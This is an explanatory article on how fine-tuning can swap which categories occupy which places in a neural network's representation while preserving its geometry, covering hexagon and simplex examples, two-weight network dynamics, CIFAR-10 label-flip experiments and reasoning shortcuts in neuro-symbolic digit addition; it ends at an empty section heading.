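# When fine-tuning swaps the categories in a neural network's representation but keeps its shape

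## What it means to keep the shape and change the labels

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the name of an object or a guess at the next word. It consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple function to each result and passes the new list to the next layer. Each number in these lists is held by a unit called a neuron, and is that neuron's activation for the given input.

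Training sets a network's weights. The loss is a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones over a set of examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, on new data or with a new objective.

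A network's representation of a set of inputs at a given layer consists of that layer's activations for those inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as a table with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. If the layer has 500 neurons, each row is a list of 500 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. When a row stands for one item, such as a word, a colour or a digit, that point is the item's embedding. Similar items often have embeddings that are close together. The geometry of the representation, or loosely its shape, is the pattern of distances and angles among the embeddings. Shifting or rotating all the points together doesn't change it. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses much the same convention, ignoring rotations and comparing only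 the relative arrangement of the points.

The head is the network's final layer, which turns a representation into a score for each category. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict a property, such as colour, from the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the embeddings vary most and projects the points onto them, so that 500-dimensional data can be shown in a flat picture.

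Suppose that someone fine-tunes a network, the loss comes down, and the PCA plot has the same shape as before. Much may still have changed inside the network, since the same ring of points could now have red where green used to be. This kind of change appears to have no standard name and no literature of its own. What is known about it comes from related work, such as research on swapped labels, shuffled vocabularies and tasks whose symmetry makes several solutions equally good.

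A relabelling is a permutation π of the categories: after it, category i occupies the position that category π(i) held before. Write D(i, j) for the original distance between the embeddings of i and j. The relabelling preserves the geometry if

D(π(i), π(j)) = D(i, j) for all pairs i, j.

If the equation fails for even one pair, the relabelling changes the geometry. The categories still occupy the same set of positions, but some pairs of categories are now closer together or further apart than before.

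### Six hues on a hexagon

In a network that sorts coloured patches into six hues, the embeddings of the hues could lie at the corners of a regular hexagon, in colour-wheel order: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta. If each corner is at distance 1 from the centre, neighbouring hues are at distance 1 from each other, hues two places apart are at distance √3 (about 1.73), and opposite hues are at distance 2. There are 15 pairs of hues.

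Six hues can fill six corners in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. Without the names, all 720 look the same, with six short distances, six medium ones and three long ones. Only 12 of the orders are geometry-preserving, meaning they keep the distance between every pair of named hues, and the other 708 change the geometry. Red can go to any of the six corners. Yellow must be at distance 1 from red, which leaves two corners. Green must be at distance 1 from yellow and √3 from red, which leaves one corner, and each remaining hue also has only one possible corner. This gives 6 × 2 = 12 orders, made up of six rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and six mirror images.

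Exchanging just two hues is always among the 708, because it leaves the other four in place. A rotation that moves any hue moves all six, and a mirror image leaves at most two in place. The table gives red's distances to the other five hues in the original order, after every hue moves one corner round, and after only red and yellow swap places.

| Pair | Original order | All hues moved one corner | Red and yellow exchanged |
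|---|---|---|---|
| red–yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red–green | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1 |
| red–cyan | 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| red–blue | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2 |
| red–magenta | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |

Yellow's distances to green, cyan, blue and magenta change too, so this swap changes eight of the 15 distances. Swapping red and green, which have one hue between them, changes only four.

All 12 orders preserve the geometry only if the hexagon is perfectly regular. If yellow moves slightly outwards from the centre, only the original order and its mirror image across the axis through yellow and blue still do. If yellow instead moves ten degrees towards red along the circle, only the original order preserves the geometry, because yellow is now closer to red than to green. If all six embeddings were equally far from each other, which is possible in five or more dimensions, all 720 orders would preserve it.

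Real colours are well towards the irregular end. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision, and asked GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, to rate the same colours from their numerical codes. An algorithm then matched the two tables of distances without using any names. It paired 91.4% of the colours with themselves, against about 1% by chance. On a regular ring a rotated or mirrored match would have fitted just as well as the correct one, so a figure that high suggests that the uneven spacing of colours is enough to identify most of them. The older GPT-3.5 managed only 11.8%. (The ratings were answers to prompts, not activations, so they are evidence about the spacing of colours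 and not about the layout inside GPT-4.)

Philosophers reached the same issue much earlier through the inverted spectrum, a thought experiment in which two people use colour words in exactly the same way, but one experiences green the way the other experiences red. For the difference to stay hidden, the space of colour similarities must have a symmetry. Palmer's *Color, consciousness, and the isomorphism constraint* found that simply reversing the rainbow would not work, though three other colour mappings might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* also reports an argument by Hilbert and Kalderon that every possible space of this kind must be asymmetrical. That may be right about experience, but it doesn't rule out symmetry in neural networks, since people also train them on tasks like arithmetic on a clock face, where the symmetry is exact.

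### Four changes that look alike

It helps to go back to the table of activations, with one row for each hue and one column for each neuron.

Neuron reordering shuffles the columns. Say one layer computes σ(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ holds the weights and σ is a function that acts on each neuron separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by W₂. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the neurons and Pᵀ the matrix that shuffles them back. Then

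W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

since it makes no difference whether the shuffle comes before or after σ, and Pᵀ then undoes it. The output is identical for every input. "Nothing's changed except where we've stored things," as Jacobson (2024), in *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry*, puts it. Each hue keeps its distance to every other hue, because a distance is a sum over neurons and the order of the sum doesn't matter. Most papers that mention "permutation symmetry" in neural networks mean this and have nothing to say about categories changing places. Whether features really do move between neurons during fine-tuning is a separate, empirical matter.

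A rotation or reflection of the whole space mixes the columns. Every activation may change, but the distances and angles among the rows stay the same. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) therefore treats two representations that differ only in this way as equivalent. If the next step in the network is linear, its weights can be changed to undo the rotation or reflection, so the output stays the same too.

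In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) set out a theorem for a large family of networks that includes language models. In these networks, the score for category y is the inner product f(x)ᵀg(y), where f(x) is the last representation of the input before the head and g(y) is the head's vector for that category. Suppose two such networks give the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors spread out enough to fill the space. Then their representations are related by f(x) = Af′(x) for some invertible matrix A, and their heads differ by the compensating change. A can stretch the space as well as turn it, so identical behaviour does not guarantee identical distances. If the two heads are also the same, A must be the identity matrix, so fine-tuning that freezes the head and leaves the outputs unchanged cannot have changed the last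 representation.

Relabelling shuffles the rows, so red's row now contains the numbers that were in yellow's row, and so on. A rotation or reflection could have produced the same result if the relabelling preserves the geometry, but not if it changes it. For example, turning the hexagon by 60 degrees puts red on yellow's old corner. We therefore can't tell a geometry-preserving relabelling from a rotation of the whole space by looking at the layer alone. The difference depends on what the rest of the network does. If the head also turns by 60 degrees, the network still labels red patches "red", but if the head stays where it was, the network labels them "yellow".

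An old probe has the same problem as an old head. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, simulated small linear networks whose weights wandered at random among settings that all computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon became inaccurate.

Each name has a fixed column at the output, so the same column always means "red". Klabunde and colleagues warn against comparing outputs with a measure that ignores column order, because it would treat two networks as equivalent even if they gave 100% probability to different classes.

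The remaining possibility is that the picture is drawn the other way round. PCA finds the line along which the points vary most, but it doesn't determine which end of the line goes on the right, so the same activations can give a plot and its mirror image on two different computers. The ambiguity is greater for a regular hexagon. Its points vary equally in every direction within their plane, so PCA doesn't determine a pair of axes, and rounding errors may set the angle of the drawing. A ring may therefore appear rotated between two plots when nothing in the network has moved, and finding out whether anything has moved takes tests that don't rely on the plot.

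### What a relabelling costs, and whether training gets there

Whether a relabelling could realistically happen in a given network depends on whether it leaves the loss unchanged and whether gradient descent can reach it from where training starts.

The answer to the first question depends on the loss at least as much as on the shape. In the hexagon example, suppose all six hues are equally common and the loss depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct name. If the head can train along with everything else, all 720 orders give the same loss, including those that change the geometry. When each hue's embedding moves to its new corner, the head's vector for that hue can move with it. The network then gives each hue's correct name the same probability that it gave the correct name of the hue previously at that corner, so the average loss is unchanged.

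Other losses are stricter. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the example of a linear network whose loss depends on its outputs only through the inner products between pairs of them. Rotating all the outputs together changes what the network computes but not its loss. If such a loss penalises any departure from the hexagon's inner products, the 12 geometry-preserving orders have the same loss and the other 708 have a higher one. An anchor, meaning a label or constraint that holds one category to a known place, rules out more orders. Anchoring red leaves two, the original and the mirror image through red and cyan. Anchoring yellow as well leaves only the original. Anchoring cyan instead of yellow would leave both, since cyan is on the mirror's axis.

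Sometimes the data contain no information about which name belongs where. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) defines label symmetry for sequences of tokens, the units of text or other symbols that a language model processes. Under this symmetry, permuting the tokens' names in any way turns a sequence into one that is equally probable.

The size of the weights can also limit which relabellings are possible. In the two-layer linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, the output is W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix Q the weights W₂Q⁻¹ and QW₁ give the same output with a different hidden representation. This leaves enough freedom that they could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the outline of an elephant with no loss of accuracy. But among the solutions with the smallest total weights, the training data determine every similarity between named items,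 and the hidden representation can vary only by rotation and reflection. So a relabelling can keep the output the same and the total weights at their minimum only if it preserves the geometry. Braun and colleagues describe which solutions exist, but don't address how training would reach them.

A tie in the loss doesn't explain why fine-tuning would move a network from one arrangement to another. Gradient descent changes the weights only when some small change would lower the loss. If the network is already at a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent won't move it towards any of the 11 other equally good arrangements. Random noise in training might make it drift, but a change in the data or the objective is a more obvious cause, since it can make the old arrangement a bad one.

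It also matters whether a change can happen gradually. The whole space can rotate gradually without changing the loss if the next layer rotates to match. The hexagon can't gradually become its mirror image within a plane, but in three or more dimensions it can flip over like a coin. Zhao and colleagues explain that discrete changes, such as reordering neurons, create separate copies of a minimum but don't in themselves provide a path between them. They also point out that two settings of the weights with equal loss can have different gradients, so further training can change them differently.

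When a two-layer linear network trains in infinitely small steps, the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ keeps its starting value, so training cannot reach a solution where that value is different, however low the loss there. This may not rule out a rotation of the hidden layer, because if the matrix starts at zero, it is also zero in the rotated solution.

Fine-tuning differs from training from scratch mainly in where training starts. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows that, on data with label symmetry, an idealised form of gradient descent that starts from a symmetric setting stays symmetric, so it treats all labels alike. Random starting weights aren't symmetric, and small chance differences in them can determine which category goes where. A fine-tuned network starts with the categories already in place and a head that matches them. If the new task is to call red patches "yellow" and yellow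 patches "red", swapping the head's vectors for those two labels is enough, and every embedding can stay where it was.

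## Fine-tuning a classifier on swapped labels: which layer takes the change

A classifier can learn swapped labels by swapping two of the head's vectors, or by swapping the embeddings and leaving the head unchanged. Both produce the same outputs. A network with only two weights is enough to show what determines which layer changes, and its training can be solved exactly.

### A network with two weights

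Let the input x be +1 for one category and −1 for the other. The network multiplies x by a weight v, which gives the representation vx, and the head multiplies that by a second weight w, so the output is wvx. Pretraining teaches the network to output 2x, which requires wv = 2. Fine-tuning then asks for −2x. With half the squared error as the loss, averaged over the two inputs, the fine-tuning loss is ½(wv + 2)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

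dw/dt = −(wv + 2)v and dv/dt = −(wv + 2)w.

Multiplying the first equation by 2w gives the rate of change of w², and multiplying the second by 2v gives the rate of change of v². Both equal −2(wv + 2)wv, so the difference w² − v² never changes.

If pretraining ended at w = 2 and v = 1, the difference w² − v² stays at 3 throughout fine-tuning. Then w² is always at least 3, so w can't reach zero or change sign, and the product wv can only turn negative if v does. Fine-tuning ends where wv = −2 and w² − v² = 3, and the only such point with a positive w is (2, −1). The head, w, falls to 1.73 on the way and then returns to 2. The two categories, which were at +1 and −1 in the representation, have swapped places and are still 2 apart.

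If pretraining ends at (1, 2) instead, the difference is −3, so v can't reach zero. Fine-tuning ends at (−1, 2), which flips the head and leaves the representation unchanged.

| Weights (w, v) after pretraining | When the output passes zero | After fine-tuning | What has flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1.73, 0) | (2, −1) | the representation |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1.73) | (−1, 2) | the head |
| (1.41, 1.41) | approaches (0, 0) | stalls at (0, 0) | nothing |

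The first two networks compute the same function before and after fine-tuning on the same data, so no test of their behaviour at either point could reveal that one swapped its categories internally and the other didn't.

The smaller weight always flips, because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. At (2, 1), v initially falls twice as fast as w and has half as far to go to reach zero. Pretraining by gradient flow also conserves w² − v², so the random weights before pretraining already determine which weight will flip during fine-tuning.

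Which layer flips depends on the layers' learning rates as well as the sizes of their weights. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a version of this network with many inputs and a separate learning rate for each layer. If the head has learning rate α and the feature weight has learning rate β, the conserved quantity in the two-weight case is βw² − αv². A network that starts at (1, 2) would flip its head under equal rates. If its feature weight instead learns ten times as fast as its head (α = 1, β = 10), the conserved quantity is 10 − 4 = 6, so the head can't reach zero, and training ends at (1, −2) with the representation flipped. Lowering the head's learning rate to disturb it less therefore makes the categories more likely to swap in the representation.

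In the balanced case, w = v, by contrast, both weights shrink at the same rate, so their product remains a square and can't become negative. They approach zero without crossing it. The loss falls from 8 to 2 and stays there, with the network giving an output of zero for both categories. The point (0, 0) is a saddle point because the gradient there is zero, but the loss would fall if one weight rose and the other fell. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proved a general theorem that covers this case. Exchanging w and v leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss is symmetric about the line w = v, and gradient descent that starts on this line never leaves it. Training on random batches doesn't move the weights off the line either, because the gradient from each example also points along it.

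An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but near a tie, a small change in the starting values can change which layer flips. The representation flips when training starts from (1.42, 1.41), but the head flips when it starts from (1.41, 1.42). In both cases, the flip follows a slow passage close to zero.

Real training departs from gradient flow in at least two ways that matter here. First, it takes steps of finite size, and a step of size η multiplies w² − v² by 1 − η²(wv + 2)². With η = 0.01, the first step shrinks the difference by only 0.16%, so the argument above still holds, but it fails with much larger steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) examines the same kind of two-weight loss and reports that small learning rates roughly conserve the gap between the weights, while rates beyond the stability limit drive it to zero. Second, weight decay,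 a common penalty on large weights, shrinks w² − v² exponentially without changing its sign. The smaller weight still flips, but after long pretraining with weight decay the two may be so close in size that a little noise could make the larger one flip instead.

### Exchanging two categories and rotating three

Larger linear networks behave much like the two-weight network when two categories exchange labels. Suppose a larger network has one output for "cat" and one for "dog". Exchanging the labels reverses the difference between these two outputs and leaves their sum and every other output unchanged. So here too, the exchange reverses the sign of a single direction.

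Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, worked out exactly how two-layer linear networks learn such reversals, assuming inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. A number λ describes the balance between the layers. It is positive when the head's weights are larger and negative when the first layer's are. The reversal succeeds at every value of λ except 0, where in theory the network converges to a saddle point. In their simulations, rounding errors moved the network off the saddle point, but only after a very long delay. They also found that layers with large starting weights stay general while layers with small ones become specific to the task, which fits the rule that the layer with smaller weights changes.

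Cycling three categories gives a different result from a swap, although both only permute the labels. In a balanced linear network whose three class embeddings form an equilateral triangle, relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A amounts to a rotation by 120 degrees. This rotation reverses no direction, so the convergence condition of Dominé and colleagues holds and the network doesn't stall. Solving the equations shows that the embeddings turn by 60 degrees and the head's vectors by 60 degrees the other way. The triangle keeps its shape and size, but each corner now lies midway between two old ones, so no category has taken another's place. If the layers are unequal, the smaller one turns more.

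(In general, a balanced network of this kind stalls if the relabelling contains a cycle with an even number of categories. Only those cycles reverse some direction exactly.)

The choice between "the head moved" and "the features moved" is therefore partly an artefact of looking only at labels swapped in pairs. When labels are swapped in longer cycles, the two layers can share the change. A researcher who then looked for categories at one another's old positions would find none, even though the representation had turned.

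### What the gradient does in a softmax classifier

Most classifiers use a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Write h for the feature vector of one image, meaning its row in the last representation before the head, and uₖ for the head's vector for class k. The score for class k is the inner product uₖ · h, and pₖ is the resulting probability. If the new label is y, the direction in which changing h lowers the loss fastest is

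u_y − (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + p_K u_K).

The gradient pushes each example's representation towards the head's vector for the new label and away from an average of all the head's vectors, weighted by the network's current probabilities. A well-trained network at first gives "cat" almost all the probability for a picture of a cat, so if that cat is relabelled "dog", the direction is almost exactly u_dog − u_cat. The direction is reversed for a dog relabelled "cat", so the two classes are pushed towards each other's places from the first step.

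The gradient also acts on the head, moving u_dog towards the features of the cat image in proportion to 1 − p_dog and u_cat away from them in proportion to p_cat. If both parts are trainable, both begin to change, and each change reduces the need for the other.

Freezing part of the network forces the change into the remaining layers. If the head is frozen, it gives the label "dog" only to feature vectors in the region where the dog score is highest, so the loss on the relabelled cats can become low only if their features move into that region. Likewise, the dogs' features must move into the old cat region. The two categories must therefore swap regions, although each one's new average need not exactly match the other's old average.

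If the features are frozen, the head has to permute. The loss is then a convex function of the head's vectors uₖ, so it has no separate local minima. As Zhao and colleagues note in their survey, adding the same vector to every uₖ leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged. A little weight decay removes that freedom and leaves a single minimum. If pretraining had reached the minimum for the old labels, the minimum for the new ones is the old head with its vectors permuted.

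Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved that when the head of a two-layer ReLU network is frozen, tuning the first layer can fail to reverse the sign of the output. In their counterexample, all the head's weights are positive and the features can't be negative, so the output can't be negative however the first layer is tuned. Tuning the head always works, because multiplying its weights by −1 reverses the sign of the output.

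That obstacle shouldn't stop two classes from changing places, however, because the cat images must move to positions that the ReLU layer already produces for dog images. The swap could still fail if the trainable layers lack the capacity to send cat images to where dog images used to go.

When nothing is frozen, the balance between layers matters again. Zhao and colleagues report that the difference between layers in a linear network is conserved for any differentiable loss, not just squared error. With ReLU, gradient flow conserves the difference between the total squared size of each neuron's incoming weights and that of its outgoing weights. This allows a rough estimate for a standard classifier. A common initialisation gives each weight a variance of one divided by the number of connections into the neuron it feeds. If the last hidden layer has 512 neurons and there are ten classes,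 the outgoing weights of each neuron start with a total squared size of about 10/512, or 0.02, while the incoming ones start at about 1. The head's weights are much smaller by this measure, so on the two-weight rule the head should take most of the change.

The estimate is only a rule of thumb, because weight decay gradually reduces the difference and a deep network has many layers below the head that can all help move the features. But it suggests that the usual practice in transfer learning, replacing the old head with a new one that has small random weights, helps to keep the features in place, because the small head should adapt to them where they already are. Keeping a large old head would instead push more of the change into the features.

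### Two experiments with relabelled photographs

In 2022 two groups fine-tuned image classifiers on permuted labels from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks were small even by the standards of the time. Both groups were mainly interested in how networks adapt to new data, and neither set out to look for categories that had changed places.

Lee and colleagues built a task called CIFAR-Flip, in which label y becomes 9 − y. This swaps aeroplanes with trucks, cars with ships, birds with horses, cats with frogs, and deer with dogs. They took a ResNet-26, a convolutional network with three blocks of layers and a head, that was already trained on the ordinary labels, and fine-tuned it for 15 passes through a small set of flipped examples. They trained either every layer or just one block with the rest frozen, and averaged the results over three runs.

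Before fine-tuning, accuracy on the flipped labels was 0%, as expected of a network that still gave the old answers. Training every layer raised it to 85.9%, while training only the head, the best single block, raised it to 93.8%. The features were frozen in the head-only runs, so every class kept its place in the representation. A permuted head is therefore enough to recover good accuracy on real photographs.

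The runs that trained every layer are harder to interpret. If they had only permuted the head, their accuracy should have been close to 93.8%, and the gap of almost eight points suggests that the features changed too. Lee and colleagues favour the explanation that training more weights than necessary on a small dataset overfits and damages what the network had already learned. The gap could also arise if the features moved only part of the way towards their new labels. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, and it would be the same for a network that had permuted its head perfectly and one that had permuted its features perfectly.

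One automatic method for choosing layers froze those whose gradients were noisy relative to their average, and it reached only 17.3% accuracy on CIFAR-Flip. A second method, which gave higher learning rates to layers with large gradients relative to their weights, reached 87.7%. So a poor choice of which layers to train can lower accuracy on this task by far more than the difference between training only the head and training everything.

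In the same paper, Lee and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of one part of a trained ResNet-26, then trained one part at a time to repair the damage. When the noise was in the head, training the head gave 91.8% accuracy. With the noisy head frozen, training only the third block, directly beneath it, gave 92.0%, while training only the second gave 61.0% and only the first gave 37.4%. The third block could evidently rearrange the features well enough to fit an altered head, while the earlier blocks mostly couldn't. Swapping labels could require the features to move much more, because noise may leave each of the head's vectors near its old direction.

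Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, looked at the representations themselves. They trained a network of four convolutional blocks on the CIFAR-10 training set with the ordinary labels, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from the test set, with five random seeds. In one condition they shifted every label by a constant s, wrapping round from 9 to 0, so images that had shared a label still shared one. In another they gave each image a random label, which destroyed the grouping. They also tried degrees of randomness in between.

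Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how far each layer's representation moved by comparing the similarities between pairs of images before and after training. Shifted labels changed the early layers somewhat more than further training on the ordinary labels did, but much less than random labels did. After fine-tuning on shifted labels, the representations were still more similar to those of the pretrained network than to those of the untrained one. After fine-tuning on random labels, they were more similar to those of the untrained network, so the network had lost much of the structure it had learned.

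The effect of random labels depended on whether the network was pretrained. When Goerttler and Obermayer trained networks from scratch, more randomness in the labels led to less change in the early layers, and they concluded that most of the memorising happened in the last layer. But when the network was already pretrained, more randomness led to more change. Results about where memorisation happens in a new network therefore need to be checked before they are applied to fine-tuning.

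For shifted labels, their findings make it unlikely that the network rebuilt its representation from scratch, and fit well with a head that permuted its vectors while the features below it mostly stayed the same. But CKA compares similarities and ignores position, so it can miss a swap. If all the cats and dogs had changed places in the last hidden layer, a cat would now be as similar to a truck as a dog used to be. If those two similarities were already equal, CKA would not detect the change. The more regularly the classes were arranged, the more CKA could have missed, and in the last hidden layer of a well-trained classifier the arrangement tends to be very regular.

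### Neural collapse makes every order of the classes the same shape

Near the end of a long training run, the last hidden layer of a classifier often settles into a pattern called neural collapse. The representations of images in each class gather close to a single point, the class mean. The class means end up equally far apart, and the head's vectors line up with them. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) credit Papyan and colleagues (2020) with the discovery and propose that the alignment comes from a balance between gradient noise, which expands the representation, and weight decay, which contracts it.

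The equally spaced points form a shape called a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Measure each class mean from the centre of all of them and scale it to length 1. The K vectors add up to zero, and by symmetry every pair has the same inner product c. Taking the inner product of one vector with the sum of them all gives 1 + (K − 1)c = 0, so

c = −1/(K − 1).

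For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, c is −1/9, so any two class means are separated by an angle of about 96 degrees and a distance of about 1.49.

Since all the distances are equal, the geometry is the same under all 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten classes. Swapping just two classes leaves the simplex unchanged, although it always changes the geometry of the hexagon of hues.

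If the last hidden layer in the experiments above was fully collapsed before and after fine-tuning, its class means would have had the same distances whether the head permuted, the features permuted, or both changed in part, so CKA would have given the same value in each case. CKA is more informative in earlier layers, where the classes are usually unevenly spaced and a swap would change the similarities. The small changes that Goerttler and Obermayer found in early layers are therefore better evidence that those layers kept their arrangement than a similar result for the last hidden layer would be.

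Collapse is rarely perfect. Ziyin and colleagues think it highly unlikely that their alignments hold exactly in every layer, and they note that the random updates of ordinary training don't die away completely. Two class means may stay slightly closer together than the rest, or one class may be more spread out than another. After a swap, these small irregularities would belong to different classes, and a precise enough comparison could detect them. A simpler way to check for a swap is to apply the pretrained head to the new features. In the two-weight network, this gives −2x if the representation flipped and 2x if it didn't.

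Collapse may also affect which side moves. Weight decay helps to produce collapse, and in the two-weight network it also drives the weights towards equal size. A classifier trained long enough to collapse may therefore begin fine-tuning near the balanced case, where the outcome is hardest to predict and learning the swapped labels takes longest. This inference comes from a linear model with two weights and would need testing on real classifiers by tracking the class means throughout fine-tuning.

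### Reshuffled labels in studies of plasticity

More recent work in continual learning uses permuted labels to study a different problem, called loss of plasticity. A network trained on a long sequence of tasks often becomes worse at learning new ones. Researchers can reshuffle the labels to make a new task without collecting new images.

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) includes a benchmark that randomly reassigns labels to CIFAR-10 classes for each new task. Each task has 5,000 images, and all images of a class share a label within a task. A companion benchmark gives each of 1,200 images its own random label, so comparing the two separates the effect of renaming classes from the effect of destroying them. *NeuMoSync* (2026) uses the same design, and *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) applies label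 shuffling to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Researchers could learn a good deal about swapped features from these sequences, because each one repeats the same intervention many times on one network. In principle, a network could follow every reshuffle by permuting its head, without moving any features. Accuracy and loss don't show whether this happens. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* also tracks rank, a measure of how many independent directions a matrix uses, but rank can't detect swapped features either, because shuffling the rows of a table of activations leaves it unchanged.

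The stall at w = v may help explain why networks lose plasticity. Ziyin argues that training tends to move networks into symmetric states like w = v, where they have less capacity and gradient descent can't move them out, so each new task starts with a more restricted network. In his experiments, ordinary linear regression kept its plasticity over a sequence of tasks, while a version that wrote each weight as a product of two weights lost it. Adding random noise directly to the gradient, or a small fixed offset to each weight, fixed the problem. In the two-weight network, either change would make w and v unequal. The network could then learn the swapped labels, but whether the head or the representation flipped would depend on which of the two weights the noise or offset happened to make smaller.

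## Digit recognisers trained only on sums

The classifiers above swapped categories because someone had changed their training labels. In neuro-symbolic learning, categories can swap even when every training label is correct, because the labels don't identify the categories. A neuro-symbolic system applies a fixed rule to what a neural network recognises in its input. The standard example is MNIST-Addition, which uses the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The network reads a digit from each of two images, the rule adds the digits, and the loss depends only on the sum. The network gets no labels for the individual digits.

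In DeepProbLog, a widely used system of this kind, the network gives each image x a probability p(a | x) of showing the digit a. The rule then gives the sum y the probability

P(y | x₁, x₂) = Σ p(a | x₁) p(b | x₂), taken over all pairs with a + b = y,

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct sum. If a picture of 2 and a picture of 3 come with the sum 5, the loss is zero when the network reads them as 2 and 3, but also when it reads them as 1 and 4. More examples narrow the choice, though not always to one reading.

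Researchers in this field call the things that the network reads, here the digits, concepts. Write c for the true concepts in an input, β for the rule, and α for the mapping from the true concepts to the ones that the network reads. A reasoning shortcut is an incorrect mapping α for which

β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the training data.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) treats such relabellings as symmetries of the rule. For example, suppose a rule outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. If the rule instead takes three bits and outputs 1 when the number of 1s is odd, the same swap makes every answer wrong.

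Some shortcuts merge concepts, for example by reading both 0 and 6 as 3. Only one-to-one shortcuts are relabellings in the sense used so far. Training can't change the rule, because it has no weights. But the network that reads the digits has its own trainable head, so a one-to-one shortcut could be in either the head or the features.

### Four digits and two sums

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example that is small enough to solve by hand. Let n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the network's readings of pictures of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The readings must all be different, and the training data contain only two sums:

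n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3.

The reading n₀ can be any of the four digits, and n₃ is then 3 − n₀. The two remaining digits also add up to 3, and n₁ and n₂ can take them in either order. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 mappings.

| n₀ | n₃ | Valid mappings, written (n₀, n₁, n₂, n₃) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3) |
| 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 3, 2) and (1, 3, 0, 2) |
| 2 | 1 | (2, 0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 0, 1) |
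| 3 | 0 | (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0) |

The first mapping is correct and the other seven are shortcuts. If the network could also merge digits, n₀ and n₁ could each be anything from 0 to 3, and there would be 16 mappings.

Labelling the picture of 1 fixes n₁ = 1. This leaves two of the eight mappings in the table, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0), the only ones with a 1 in second place. Takemura and colleagues write in their introduction that four remain, but the worked example in their appendix also finds two. As with the anchors on the hexagon of hues, it matters which category gets the second label. Adding n₀ = 0 leaves only the correct mapping, while labelling the picture of 2 would add nothing, since n₁ = 1 already forces n₂ = 2.

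The eight mappings give the same loss whatever the geometry of the network's representation. If the four digits had embeddings at the corners of a square, with 0 opposite 3 and 1 opposite 2, the eight mappings would be the square's rotations and reflections, so all of them would preserve the geometry. If the embeddings were evenly spaced along a line in numerical order, only the correct mapping and the complete reversal (3, 2, 1, 0) would preserve it. The other six would change the geometry without changing the loss, which depends only on the sums.

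### Ruling out every swap is not enough

An obvious way to check for shortcuts is to exchange two digits in the correct mapping and see whether any training sum breaks. Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of constraints with no one-to-one shortcuts must pass this test. They also show that a set can pass the test and still have such shortcuts. Their example uses three digits and two constraints, n₁ = n₀ + 1 and n₂ = n₁ + 1 (modulo 3, so 0 follows 2).

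The valid mappings are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The last two are shortcuts, and each moves all three digits. The swap test misses both because exchanging any two digits reverses the cyclic order and breaks a constraint. One label would remove both shortcuts, since fixing any reading determines the other two. With ten digits, only 45 of the 3,628,799 incorrect relabellings are single swaps, so the test covers very few of them.

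A full check for shortcuts must search all the mappings. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of constraints is free of one-to-one shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, but it stopped counting at 10,000 mappings and reached that limit on several. Requiring the mapping to be one-to-one removed every shortcut in only two of the eight tasks.

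### Counting the mappings that fit

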